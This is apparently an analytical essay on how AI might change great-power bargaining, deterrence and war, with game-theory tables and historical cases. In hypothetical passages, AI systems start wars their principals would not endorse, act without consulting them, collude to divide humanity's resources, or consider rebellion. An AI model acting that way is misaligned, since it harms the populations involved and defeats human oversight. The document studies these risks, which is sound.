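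Protecting data centres undermines MAIM, which deters a bid for dominance only while each side's data centres remain vulnerable, much as mutual assured destruction requires that neither side can shield its cities. A state that makes its data centres safe from sabotage can also build whatever it likes in them. Rideout accepts this and relies on the defender's ability to cope with the result. It is the better choice if the shift in power will be modest and slow enough to counter, as CNAS thinks possible, but less reassuring if Aschenbrenner is right that the shift will be large and fast.

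Once both states had superintelligences, MAIM would apply to their successors, and its conditions would be harder to meet. The existing systems might be running the economy and the armed forces, so an attack on their computers would be hard to distinguish from general war. Each state's system would look for ways into the other's data centres while closing off its own. Nobody knows whether this would favour attack or defence. Training might also come to need much less computing power, which would let a state hide it.

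### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

If sabotage fails as a deterrent, a state could still threaten to use nuclear weapons. Tan assumes that the winner of the AI race dominates the loser completely, but a loser that could still destroy the winner's cities would not be helpless. It could do so only if enough of its nuclear weapons survived a first strike.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could overpower its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it would no longer have to fear them. Several inventions could lead to a monopoly. Better sensors might reveal submarines hidden in the ocean. AI might locate every mobile missile launcher on land, or run a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive a first strike. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities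 Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that a disarming strike is attractive because it could begin and end a great-power war within hours.

Such a strike has to be nearly perfect. Suppose B has 12 missile submarines at sea, and A has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. A then has only a 54 per cent chance of destroying all 12. Even if the chance for each is 99 per cent, there is about an 11 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives, and it may carry enough warheads to devastate A. Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff, ignoring the cost of the strike itself, implies that A should attack at those odds only if victory is worth more than about 13 per cent of what it would lose to retaliation. That would deter most governments, though perhaps not one that thought its own survival was at stake. The chances may also not be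 independent, since a new sensor might reveal all the submarines or, if B had found a way to fool it, none.

Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. He doesn't expect it to make possible a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against missiles. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test them in the real world before relying on them. The defender can also respond in many ways, such as building decoys, moving its forces at random, disconnecting its control systems from outside networks and adding other means of delivering warheads. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear rival.

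Goldstein and Salib are less certain but give some technical reasons why arsenals might be hard to disable. Nuclear weapons and missiles can work with technology from the 1950s. The weapons are not networked, so no one can hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. The United States divides its arsenal among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Greater intelligence also would not make the sound of a submarine's engine carry farther through churning seawater, which limits how easily submarines can be found.

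Fearon's case seems stronger when both sides have superintelligences than when only one does. A state facing a far more capable rival might not think of the right countermeasures or have time to build them. If its own system is about as good as the attacker's, it can look for the same weaknesses and repair them first. A superintelligence might use very good simulations in place of real tests, but it would still need accurate information about where the enemy's forces were, and the enemy could keep moving them.

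The harder problem may be what each side believes. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, whether or not it can do it. They could attack first because they fear a rival will soon be able to disarm them, even if that is impossible. If A's system had found a way to track submarines, A would keep quiet, because B would change its tactics as soon as it knew. If A had no such method, it could not easily prove that. A's silence therefore doesn't reassure B, which can't tell whether A has the method.

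A frightened state would probably make its arsenal harder to disable, and Goldstein and Salib describe extreme measures it might take. It could let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent one. It could install a "dead hand", which fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal. It could even hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate all of it at once, which might cause a nuclear winter regardless of the enemy's missile defences. These measures would preserve deterrence against a deliberate attack, but they would also make it more likely that a false alarm or a rebellious officer could start a war.

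Even if deterrence survived all this, it would work only against the gravest threats. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with a monopoly on AGI could win proxy wars at little risk to itself, and might start more of them, without necessarily making nuclear war more likely. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A dispute over a stretch of seabed would have similar stakes. If both states had superintelligences, nuclear weapons might keep each from invading the other, but the seabed would still go to whichever side did better at bargaining or in a limited war.

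## Theory: how national loyalty changes the payoffs

In the examples so far, each side has cared only about its own gains and losses. A system loyal to A could be like that, but it could also care somewhat about the welfare of B's people, or want B to do badly. Economists often represent such attitudes by multiplying the other party's payoff by a weight and adding the result to one's own payoff. In *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018), for example, the weight is positive for altruism, negative for spite and zero for indifference.

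### Concern and rivalry in the bargaining range

Let each side value its own payoff plus w times the other's, with w below 1. In Fearon's model, a deal that gives A the share x is then worth x + w(1 − x) to A, while war is worth (p − cA) + w(1 − p − cB). Solving for the x at which these are equal gives the least that A will accept. The same steps for B give the most it will concede:

- A's minimum is p − (cA + w·cB)/(1 − w)
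- B's maximum concession is p + (cB + w·cA)/(1 − w)

The bargaining range is the gap between them, which is (cA + cB)(1 + w)/(1 − w) wide. When w is zero, this is cA + cB, as before. The table uses the original seabed numbers, where A wins with probability 0.6 and war costs A 0.1 and B 0.2.

| w | A's minimum | B's maximum concession | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
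| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

In the first row, A can't have more than the whole seabed, so the range really stops at 1 and is 0.8 wide.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, describe two effects of spite that appear in the fraction. A spiteful side minds less when war destroys resources on both sides, which is why the numerator contains 1 + w. It also values winning more because its rival ends up with less, which is why the denominator contains 1 − w. At w = −0.5, A counts half of B's loss of 0.2 as a gain, which cancels A's own loss of 0.1, so A sees no net loss from the destruction.

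The formula is an illustration built on the standard model, and real attitudes would be less tidy. In it, the bargaining range narrows when a system wants the rival to lose, but not when it serves its own nation and ignores the other. If both sides care only about how far ahead they are, w is −1, and there is no deal that both prefer to war.

Except in an extreme case, the bargaining range closes completely only if each side wants the other to lose. If A's weight is −1 and B is indifferent to A's losses, any share for A between 0.65 and 0.8 is still acceptable to both. Against an indifferent B, the range disappears only if A cares about nothing except B's losses. Clifton and colleagues call this pure spite and consider it unlikely.

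Milder rivalry still matters because the other causes of war can then lead to war even when they are weaker. With both weights at −0.5, a disagreement of more than 0.1 about A's chance of winning is enough to prevent a deal, down from 0.3. In the earlier example of a declining power that placed almost no value on the present, A would attack if it expected its chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.07, down from 0.2.

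Even a system that cares only about A's safety and has no hatred of B has a reason to treat B's gains as A's losses if B would turn its share of the seabed into weapons. This kind of rivalry exists because B can't credibly promise not to use its gains against A, so a treaty that both sides could enforce would remove it. A treaty would not change the preferences of a system that wanted B to suffer for its own sake.

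### Leader, government or population

Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders* explains that a leader's personal stakes can be modeled as a change in the cost of war. Suppose A's leader would gain prestige worth 0.35 from fighting. For a system loyal to the leader, cA is then 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25, and the leader will accept no less than 0.85. B will concede at most 0.8, so there is no deal, although A's population would have accepted anything above 0.5.

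In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1 and faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country. The ratio can be below 1 if, say, the leader would lose office after a defeat.

Suppose two equally rich countries have an even chance of winning a war. War costs each a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's. On average, each country stands to gain 20 per cent of its wealth and lose 30 per cent, so neither population should want to fight. A leader with a bias of 2 counts the gains double, as 40 per cent, and wants war. If the other leader is unbiased, they can buy peace, because they would pay up to 10 per cent of their country's wealth and the aggressor will settle for 5. But if the other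 leader has a bias of 1.4, war looks to them like a loss of only 2 per cent. They wouldn't start a war, but they also wouldn't pay the 5 per cent needed to prevent one.

Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased leaders can always agree on a payment that avoids war if treaties are binding. This result makes loyalty to the population look safer than loyalty to a leader, though populations can also be vengeful and might care less about a war fought only by machines.

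A population may also have a reason to choose a biased agent. According to Jackson and Morelli, when countries can make payments to avoid war, at least one of them will choose a biased leader, because such a leader extracts more. In the seabed example, A has the same incentive, since giving its system a weight of −0.5 raises the minimum it will accept from 0.5 to 0.6. If B does the same, its maximum concession falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and the two can agree only between 0.6 and 0.7. A state might be able to specify its AI system's temperament, whereas voters can only guess at a candidate's. Jackson and Morelli find that choosing biased leaders can lead to war if countries make the choice without knowing exactly how rich and powerful the other side is.

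If a system is loyal to a government, the government's own survival becomes part of its payoff. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders concede more readily when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on their hold on office, and when losing office is not too terrible. They find that this helps predict which kinds of non-democratic regime get into wars. Suppose B's leader would have a 30 per cent chance of staying in power after a deal that gives up most of the seabed, and a 40 per cent chance after a war, which is B's chance of winning. A system that only wanted to keep the leader in power would fight, while one that served the population would take any deal that left B more than 0.2. If deposed leaders could retire safely, the extra ten percentage points would matter less to the leader.

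If defeat would end the state, losing a war becomes much worse, which should make both sides more willing to settle. But a peace that leaves a state at its rival's mercy also becomes much worse, which could make that state less willing to accept such a peace. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call it "trampling" when a country uses an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that expected to be trampled might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. A system loyal to the population might accept less risk, since people can outlive their government, although that depends on how the conqueror would treat them.

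### Wants that level off, and deals made early

Fearon assumed that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A side dislikes gambles more when the value of each additional part of the prize falls faster. Suppose a side values any share of the prize at the square root of that share. Half the prize is then worth about 0.71 to it, while an even chance of winning everything is worth 0.5, so it would accept any guaranteed share above a quarter instead of the gamble. Two such sides could find a deal even if fighting destroyed nothing, because each would accept less than its expected share to avoid the risk.

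Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the United States and China. In its example, one country will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1. Each country values resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If each is equally likely to win, the gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas sharing equally would give each 5,000.

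The gain from a deal is what remains after each side receives as much as the gamble of fighting is worth to it. This gain shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict.

| US chance of winning | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both countries would accept an equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. If the United States had a 99 per cent chance, it would insist on about 91 per cent of the resources.

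Forethought concludes that both countries should want to make the deal early, even if one is already ahead. If they reason well, today's odds are the average of what they expect tomorrow's to be, so neither can expect its odds to improve. But a shift either way tends to reduce the gain. If the odds are even today and will be 90 to 10 one way or the other tomorrow, waiting is certain to cut the gain from 98 to 60 per cent. If the division of the gain were fixed, the stronger side would do better to wait. The weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now, and both are still better off.

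All of this assumes that extra resources quickly lose value as a side gains more. If each unit were as valuable as the last, the gain in this example would vanish, because the gamble destroys almost nothing. A population that mainly wants comfort and safety probably fits the assumption, but a leader who wants to have no equal, or a government that wants to spread its creed as far as possible, may not. A loyal system would presumably value resources the way its principal does.

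Enforcement is the other difficulty, since the country that turns out to be stronger could later take everything. The same logarithmic values make this less tempting. Going from 5,000 units to 10,000 adds little value, so a country would break an equal deal only if it was more than about 92 per cent sure of success, as a country with a decisive advantage would be.

Forethought suggests that the two could grow in step, so neither had such an advantage and each could punish small breaches. That works only if each can observe the other's strength and no single breach is decisive. Another option is a 20-year deal with a promise to renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. A fixed term limits the harm from a bad deal, but it gives both sides a reason to race for the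 stronger position as the end approaches. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these measures would work, but calls deals between great powers the least tractable of those it considers. It also worries that leaders would sign away enormous resources before they were wise enough to judge their value.

### Wars that the principal would not want

A system can share its principal's aims and still start a war the principal would regret. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) calls this unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict that the principal, on reflection, would not have approved of when the system was deployed. If a leader agrees to the war later, under the pressure of a crisis, it is still unendorsed.

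A loyal system gets into a conflict its principal doesn't want only if two things go wrong. First, the system is bad at some part of cooperation, such as making credible commitments, or it misunderstands what its principal wants from the dispute. Second, it doesn't consult its principal, or consulting doesn't help.

For example, suppose A's system puts A's losses from a war over the seabed at 0.1, when A's government would put them at 0.4. The system values war at 0.5 and turns down an offer of 0.45. The government would have valued war at 0.2 and accepted the offer. The system could make this mistake even if it predicted every casualty correctly, because the error is in how it weighs the losses.

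A principal can also have preferences about how to bargain, such as how long to think before making an irrevocable demand. These are harder to learn because the principal may never have considered them. In a commitment race, a loyal system might bind its state to a demand within minutes, using a fairness rule that nobody in the government had chosen.

Checking with the principal before any irreversible step should prevent many of these wars, but it takes time. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems faithful to different people would inherit those people's conflicts and act on them too fast for any existing human process to settle them. It also argues that humans must run the process that finally settles a conflict, because no AI system would have everyone's consent. If that is right, the enforcers and arbitrators in earlier proposals would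 need human approval after they are set up as well as before. States in a hurry might not wait for it, and a government in a commitment race may already have given up its veto.

Faithfulness to human advisers could cause errors. Human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other's loss, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. A system that learned from their decisions could set w close to −1 when its principal, thinking calmly, would set it near zero. Clifton and colleagues warn more generally that an AI might copy biases that make people more prone to conflict than they would like to be.

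### How training could produce spite

A developer could also create a spiteful system without any spiteful data, by rewarding success relative to others. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld describes this problem in tournaments where people submit strategies for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Organisers usually reward the highest-ranked strategies. Suppose a player can occasionally make an opponent lose 100 points, secretly and without losing any itself. A player who cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about rank always should, and should even give up a few points for the chance.

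Harming a random opponent rarely changes a player's own rank when there are many players, but when there are only two, rank depends entirely on who has more. Each player then values the rival's loss as much as an equal gain of its own, which corresponds to a weight of −1 on the rival's payoff in the formula. A state would reward this attitude if it prepared its system by having it fight simulated wars against a model of the rival and kept whichever version won by the largest margin.

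Oesterheld would remove the incentive to harm opponents in tournaments by splitting the strategies into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so an opponent's failure doesn't improve its rank. A state could similarly compare candidate systems on how well each served its own side in the same set of disputes, ignoring how badly the opponent did.

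Macé and colleagues describe other ways a system could become spiteful. A spiteful system may get better deals in training because its opponents expect it to fight, just as a weight of −0.5 raises A's minimum. A system may also imitate people who retaliate even when retaliating doesn't benefit them, or learn to punish cheats and then apply the habit too widely. Among humans, a general wish to harm others is rare, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is nearly universal, and hostility to outsiders has played a large part in wars and genocides. Training that makes teams compete for scarce resources could favour hostility to a particular group, which for a national system would be the rival nation.

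All of this is a hypothesis about what training might favour. A system that behaves spitefully in a training game may not want its rival ruined outside the game, and Macé and colleagues say it is very unclear how training shapes the goals of a system that has escaped its developers' intentions. Spite is also hard to test for. A system that never punished anyone could not deter anyone, so a tester would have to find out whether the system punishes to prevent future harm or because it values the punishment.

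A state might also fear that a less spiteful system would get worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals often won't know how spiteful a system is or adjust to it. This argument is weaker for superintelligences that can inspect each other, because a rival would then know how spiteful the system is.

### When disloyal systems make peace

If neither system is actually loyal, the danger may be that they agree too easily. The bargaining model includes only the interests of the parties who bargain. Two systems with their own aims would avoid the losses of war by settling, and they could divide what belongs to both populations and leave neither with anything. Shared code, sealed boxes and jointly built successors would help them reach such a deal. The scenario *AI 2027* describes a deal of this kind.

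Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values, a single system would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population of systems would. Humans might also have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. They see the main danger as humans becoming a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AI systems, so they think a lower chance of conflict makes humans safer.

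That argument is weaker when there are only two systems. If their chances of sharing humanity's values are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one does. Similar training methods would probably make the two more likely to fail together. One loyal system might be enough to expose a plot, because it would have no reason to join. If both are disloyal, peace between them removes the rivalry that might have led either to seek human allies.

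States could try to stop collusion by forbidding their systems to communicate, but then the systems could not negotiate treaties either. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests instead making AI systems place little value on additional resources once they have a certain amount. A disloyal system of this kind may prefer a modest, reliable payment from humans to a risky rebellion. Roughly, it will cooperate if it thinks humans are more likely to pay than a rebellion is to succeed. The approach suits early systems better than superintelligences, which might be nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed, especially if two of them acted together.

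### Writing respect for sovereignty into an AI system

A loyal system could also have limits on what it will do for its state. In February 2026, Patell and Guest proposed that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want an AI system to behave. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and elsewhere. The aim is to make preventive war less likely by reassuring rivals that America would not violate their sovereignty even if it could. The system would still take America's side in ordinary disputes.

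A modest version of the rule would signal intent, and the government could strengthen that signal by making the rule harder to remove. A more ambitious version would make every American system refuse to help trample another state, whoever gave the order. American leaders would then be unable to use AI to trample other states, so rivals would no longer have to trust them.

Patell and Guest think proving compliance would be extremely difficult. A rival would have to believe that the systems it knows about will refuse and that no secret system would obey. Checking the known systems requires inspecting designs that America wants to keep secret. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Even a successful inspection could soon be out of date, because anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse.

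Successor systems would also have to follow the rule. A system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked it, but nobody knows how to make a behaviour persist reliably over many generations of systems. Such a method would also make it harder to correct a system with faulty goals, and others could use it to make bad principles permanent. The rule might also have to cover research, since a system that would never attack anyone could still invent something that lets its government do so.

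Expensive gestures of goodwill do not solve these problems. A state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained state would, so it would be just as willing to make such gestures. Leaders can also change their minds or lose office once their state has overwhelming power. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that America would recover only by keeping its word, such as assets held in escrow, but these might have to be enormous to outweigh what America could gain by breaking its word.

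They argue that partial reassurance may still be enough, because a rival would be unsure about several things. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that America would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that America would then trample the rival. The overall risk of being trampled is 15 per cent. If the rule in the specifications lowers the last figure to 30 per cent, the overall risk falls to 9 per cent. That would prevent a war if the rival's threshold for attacking was 10 per cent.

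The rule protects only a state's existence, though, and rivals can also fight over smaller stakes. In the earlier example, A attacked because this year counted for only a fifth of the seabed's value. A would have kept the peace only if it had been assured a share of at least 0.375 in later years. A promise that B's system would never destroy A's state would not have assured A any of that share.

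## The record of states: past rivalries and present conduct

Governments have often had to decide whether to fight a rising rival before it became too strong. Their decisions are the closest thing there is to a test of Powell's argument about declining powers. But each decision had several causes, and historians rarely agree on how much each cause mattered.

### How often a rising power brings war

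In *Destined for War*, Allison (2017) assembled the best-known collection of cases, looking for every instance since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He found sixteen, and twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

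Another historian could easily count the cases differently. Nye points out in *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017) that it is unclear what counts as one. Britain let Prussia build a German empire in 1871 and fought that empire in 1914, which could be one case or two. Chan criticises Allison's choice of cases at length in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020). Some of the pairs also fit the description poorly. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 with a much smaller economy and no prospect of overtaking it.

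Missing cases probably matter more than doubtful ones. A state's rise that alarmed nobody leaves little record, so a search for dangerous rivalries will tend to miss it. If Allison overlooked twelve peaceful cases, the rate of war would fall from 75 per cent to 43 per cent.

Organski and Kugler found a lower rate in *The War Ledger* (1980), which compares pairs of leading powers between 1860 and 1975. The strongest contenders fought only when one was overtaking the other, and did so in five of the ten cases where this happened. A world war counts once for each pair that fought in it, so these five cases are not independent. Neither study isolates the shifts in power that matter most in Powell's argument, which are too large and fast for the rising side to compensate its rival.

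Preemption looks rarer still. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Reiter (1995) examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He found other motives even in these three. He suggests that leaders hold back partly because striking first makes them look like the aggressor and loses them political support.

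This is only partly reassuring, because Reiter's figure is a share of wars and does not show how often states attack when striking first would bring a large advantage. If only six crises in the period offered such an advantage, half of them ended in preemption. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a single morning in 1967, and few states have ever had an opening like that. If AI made such openings common, for instance through cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces, Reiter's count would be a poor guide to how often states would strike first.

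### Germany's fear of Russia

In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Moltke thought Germany could still more or less hold its own, but he did not know how it would cope after that. He wanted the government to bring about a war soon. Jagow, who wrote down the conversation only after the First World War, says he refused.

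Moltke had reasons for alarm. Russia was adopting a "Great Programme" that would enlarge its peacetime army by roughly 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways towards the German border. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its troops. The railways would let Russia assemble them faster, which could ruin the plan even if the Russian army did not grow.

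According to the diary of his adviser Kurt Riezler, the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg spoke in July 1914 of Russia's growth as a nightmare that weighed on Germany more and more. Historians dispute whether Riezler later rewrote those pages. Bethmann Hollweg conceded in 1918 that the war had been, in a sense, preventive.

This closely fits the theory. Both sides could see Russia's growth shifting the balance of power, and no Russian government could have bound its successors not to use the larger army. The war also shows how preventive and preemptive motives combine, since Germany's plan required it to attack almost as soon as Russia mobilised.

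But Germany did not attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan, was in the middle of a revolution and was bound to recover, which suggests that fear of decline was not enough to cause a war. Germans also disagreed about whether their country was declining. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes argued in 1911 that a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. Some historians, following Fritz Fischer, think German leaders mainly wanted to expand. Others stress that Berlin hoped Russia would back down over Serbia, which would make the war a failed gamble about Russia's resolve, closer to Fearon's problem of private information than to Powell's commitment problem. The German case supports the claim that expected decline can push a government towards war, but it does not show that the push is usually strong enough to cause one.

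### Strikes on a rival's weapons programme

A state can also attack a project that threatens to change the balance of power, as rivals would under MAIM. American officials considered stopping China from getting the bomb in 1963 and 1964 (Burr and Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). President Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance less than others feared, and that bombing would probably only delay it. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first weapon a month later.

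Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) finds that Iraq had only been drifting towards a nuclear weapon before the raid, and that it began a much more determined secret programme afterwards. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into giving up its programme have not succeeded so far, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

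These cases count somewhat against MAIM. In each, the target was far weaker than the state considering an attack, and its sites were large and few. In 1964 the stronger side still chose not to attack, although it could see the test coming. An AI project might leave less time to decide, and a government that expected to lose everything might be less patient than Johnson's.

### Inspections that reveal too much

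Many of these dilemmas would be milder if states could check each other's promises. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why they seldom do. Arming is wasteful for the same reason war is. The two sides could keep the same balance with fewer weapons and save the money. Yet arms races are common and agreements to stop them are rare.

Coe and Vaynman trace this to a trade-off in monitoring. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but what they reveal may also help an enemy attack it. Suppose B will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it, and that a treaty is worth 0.1 of the seabed to B because both sides save on weapons. If inspections that thorough would lower B's chance of winning a later war by 0.05, B can accept them. If they would lower it by 0.2, B may well refuse, even if it does not intend to cheat.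 Less thorough inspections would be safe for B, but A could not rely on them to deter cheating.

Their clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq got rid of most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing inspectors. Records captured after 2003 show that the regime feared inspections would help its enemies find and strike its leaders. The fear had some basis, since American intelligence used the inspections to listen in on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States and Britain bombed some of those services in December 1998. Outsiders mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had the weapons. Iraq faced almost exactly the same problem as the army with a weak point in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example.

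Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together with Iraq's, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but three cases are too few to establish how often the trade-off decides the outcome.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually found ways to verify limits on their nuclear weapons. The agreements of 1972 relied on satellites, because neither side could easily stop the other from photographing its missile silos. The START treaty of 1991 added on-site inspections, and New START, in force from 2011, refined them. Under New START, each side told the other how many warheads were on every deployed missile at a base. Inspectors then picked one missile, and their hosts opened it so they could count the warheads.

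The hosts could cover the warheads before inspectors counted them, so the inspectors learned nothing about their design. Inspectors could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared to be non-nuclear really was. They visited submarines in port, which left the boats on patrol as hard to find as before.

Such limited access worked because a few random checks can expose widespread cheating. New START allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. If a state had secretly overloaded one missile in five, ten random checks would find at least one of them about 89 per cent of the time. Finding a secret factory elsewhere would require other methods, which the treaties left mostly to satellites and spies.

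The covers revealed one fact about a warhead while hiding the rest, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box would do for a program. But missiles suit this treatment unusually well. They are large, there are a few hundred of them, and counting them gives the other side most of the information it needs, whereas AI capability cannot be counted. Giving inspectors access to an AI system is also riskier, because anyone who copies its weights has the system, while an inspector cannot carry off a missile.

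Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House thinks a revival of treaties like it is unlikely, because there are now three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes in several regions. The two governments stopped wanting to inspect each other while Russia was at war in Ukraine, though the technical methods of checking had not failed.

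### Enforcers above states

When the thirteen American states won independence, they were in some ways separate countries. Their common Congress could not tax, and settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania fought over the same valley. Hendrickson, in *Peace Pact* (2003), reads the Constitution of 1787 partly as a settlement meant to keep the states from fighting one another as Europe's states did. The Constitution barred the states from keeping armies in peacetime without Congress's consent, gave the federal government its own courts and the power to tax, and guaranteed small states an equal vote in the Senate, which they cannot lose without their consent.

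The American union is the best precedent for rivals that build an enforcer over themselves, and it broke down after 73 years. By 1860 the slave states expected to be a permanent minority. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any of them. To reassure them, Congress passed a constitutional amendment in early 1861 that would have permanently barred federal interference with slavery in the states. Seven states had already seceded, and none came back. Those states had many motives, but a guarantee from the growing free states meant little to them because they expected those states to control the government from then on. The regular army had only about 16,000 men, most of them on the western frontier, so the federal government could not stop the secession. The civil war that followed killed at least 620,000 people.

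The American founders were also in a different position from two superpowers. Their states shared a language and had recently fought a common enemy, and Britain and Spain still held territory around them. Riker (1964) argued in *Federalism* that states generally federate because of an outside military threat or the chance to expand. Two rival superintelligent states would have no stronger outsider to fear, unless they came to see uncontrolled AI as one.

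France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952, because weapons production depended on them. Two years later the French parliament rejected a plan for a common army, and the European Union still has none. Its court can fine member states, and the Commission can deduct the money from payments it owes them, as it did with Poland after 2021. A member that objects can still leave, as Britain did in 2020.

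No two members of the European Union have fought each other, which is remarkable for France and Germany. But American troops, the Soviet threat and democratic government all arrived in western Europe at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the peace the Union produced. The Union has also never had to disarm a member that wanted to fight. The European case suggests that rivals can become safer by pooling the industry they would need for war, which for AI would be chips and data centres. It gives less support to the idea of an armed enforcer, because the governments considered creating one and decided against it.

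### The dead hand

A state might have a machine carry out its threats so that nobody can call them off. The usual example is the Soviet system Perimeter, or the "dead hand". Blair described it in the *New York Times* in 1993, and Hoffman gives a fuller account in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. The Perimeter system, which came into service in 1985, was designed to make retaliation possible even then. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the general staff, authority to order retaliation passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

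The system still had people in the bunker. Its designers had considered a version with no humans, but according to Hoffman, the Soviet leadership rejected it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* treats it as likely that Soviet sensors alone could trigger a launch, which probably overstates how automatic the system was. The Soviet Union wanted a human to make the last decision even though it expected its leaders to die in the first minutes of an attack.

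Perimeter was also a strange sort of threat, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and a commitment deters only those who know about it. According to Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it, the purpose was to calm the Soviet side. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real instead of launching immediately. One false warning came in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

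The commitment race theory predicts that states will rush to bind themselves and make sure that everyone knows. Perimeter fits this prediction badly because it was secret and left open the option of backing out. One system in one country is weak evidence, but the incentive to keep that option seems to have been stronger than the theory allows for, at least among people who would have died in the war.

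### What no human negotiator could do

None of these negotiators could be copied, inspected or rewritten. This limits all the precedents above, though it affects some more than others.

It matters most for inspection. An AI inspector that worked like DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box, reporting only whether a site complied, could let states avoid the failures that Coe and Vaynman describe.

A state's ability to rewrite its AI system's aims could make its commitments easier or harder to trust. Congress in 1861 could offer a constitutional amendment, but it could not determine what future majorities would want, and no Russian minister in 1914 could determine what a future tsar would want. A state could in principle fix its AI system's aims in a way the other side could check. But it could also change those aims overnight, whereas a human foreign minister brings the same habits to the next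 meeting, and rivals learn to read them.

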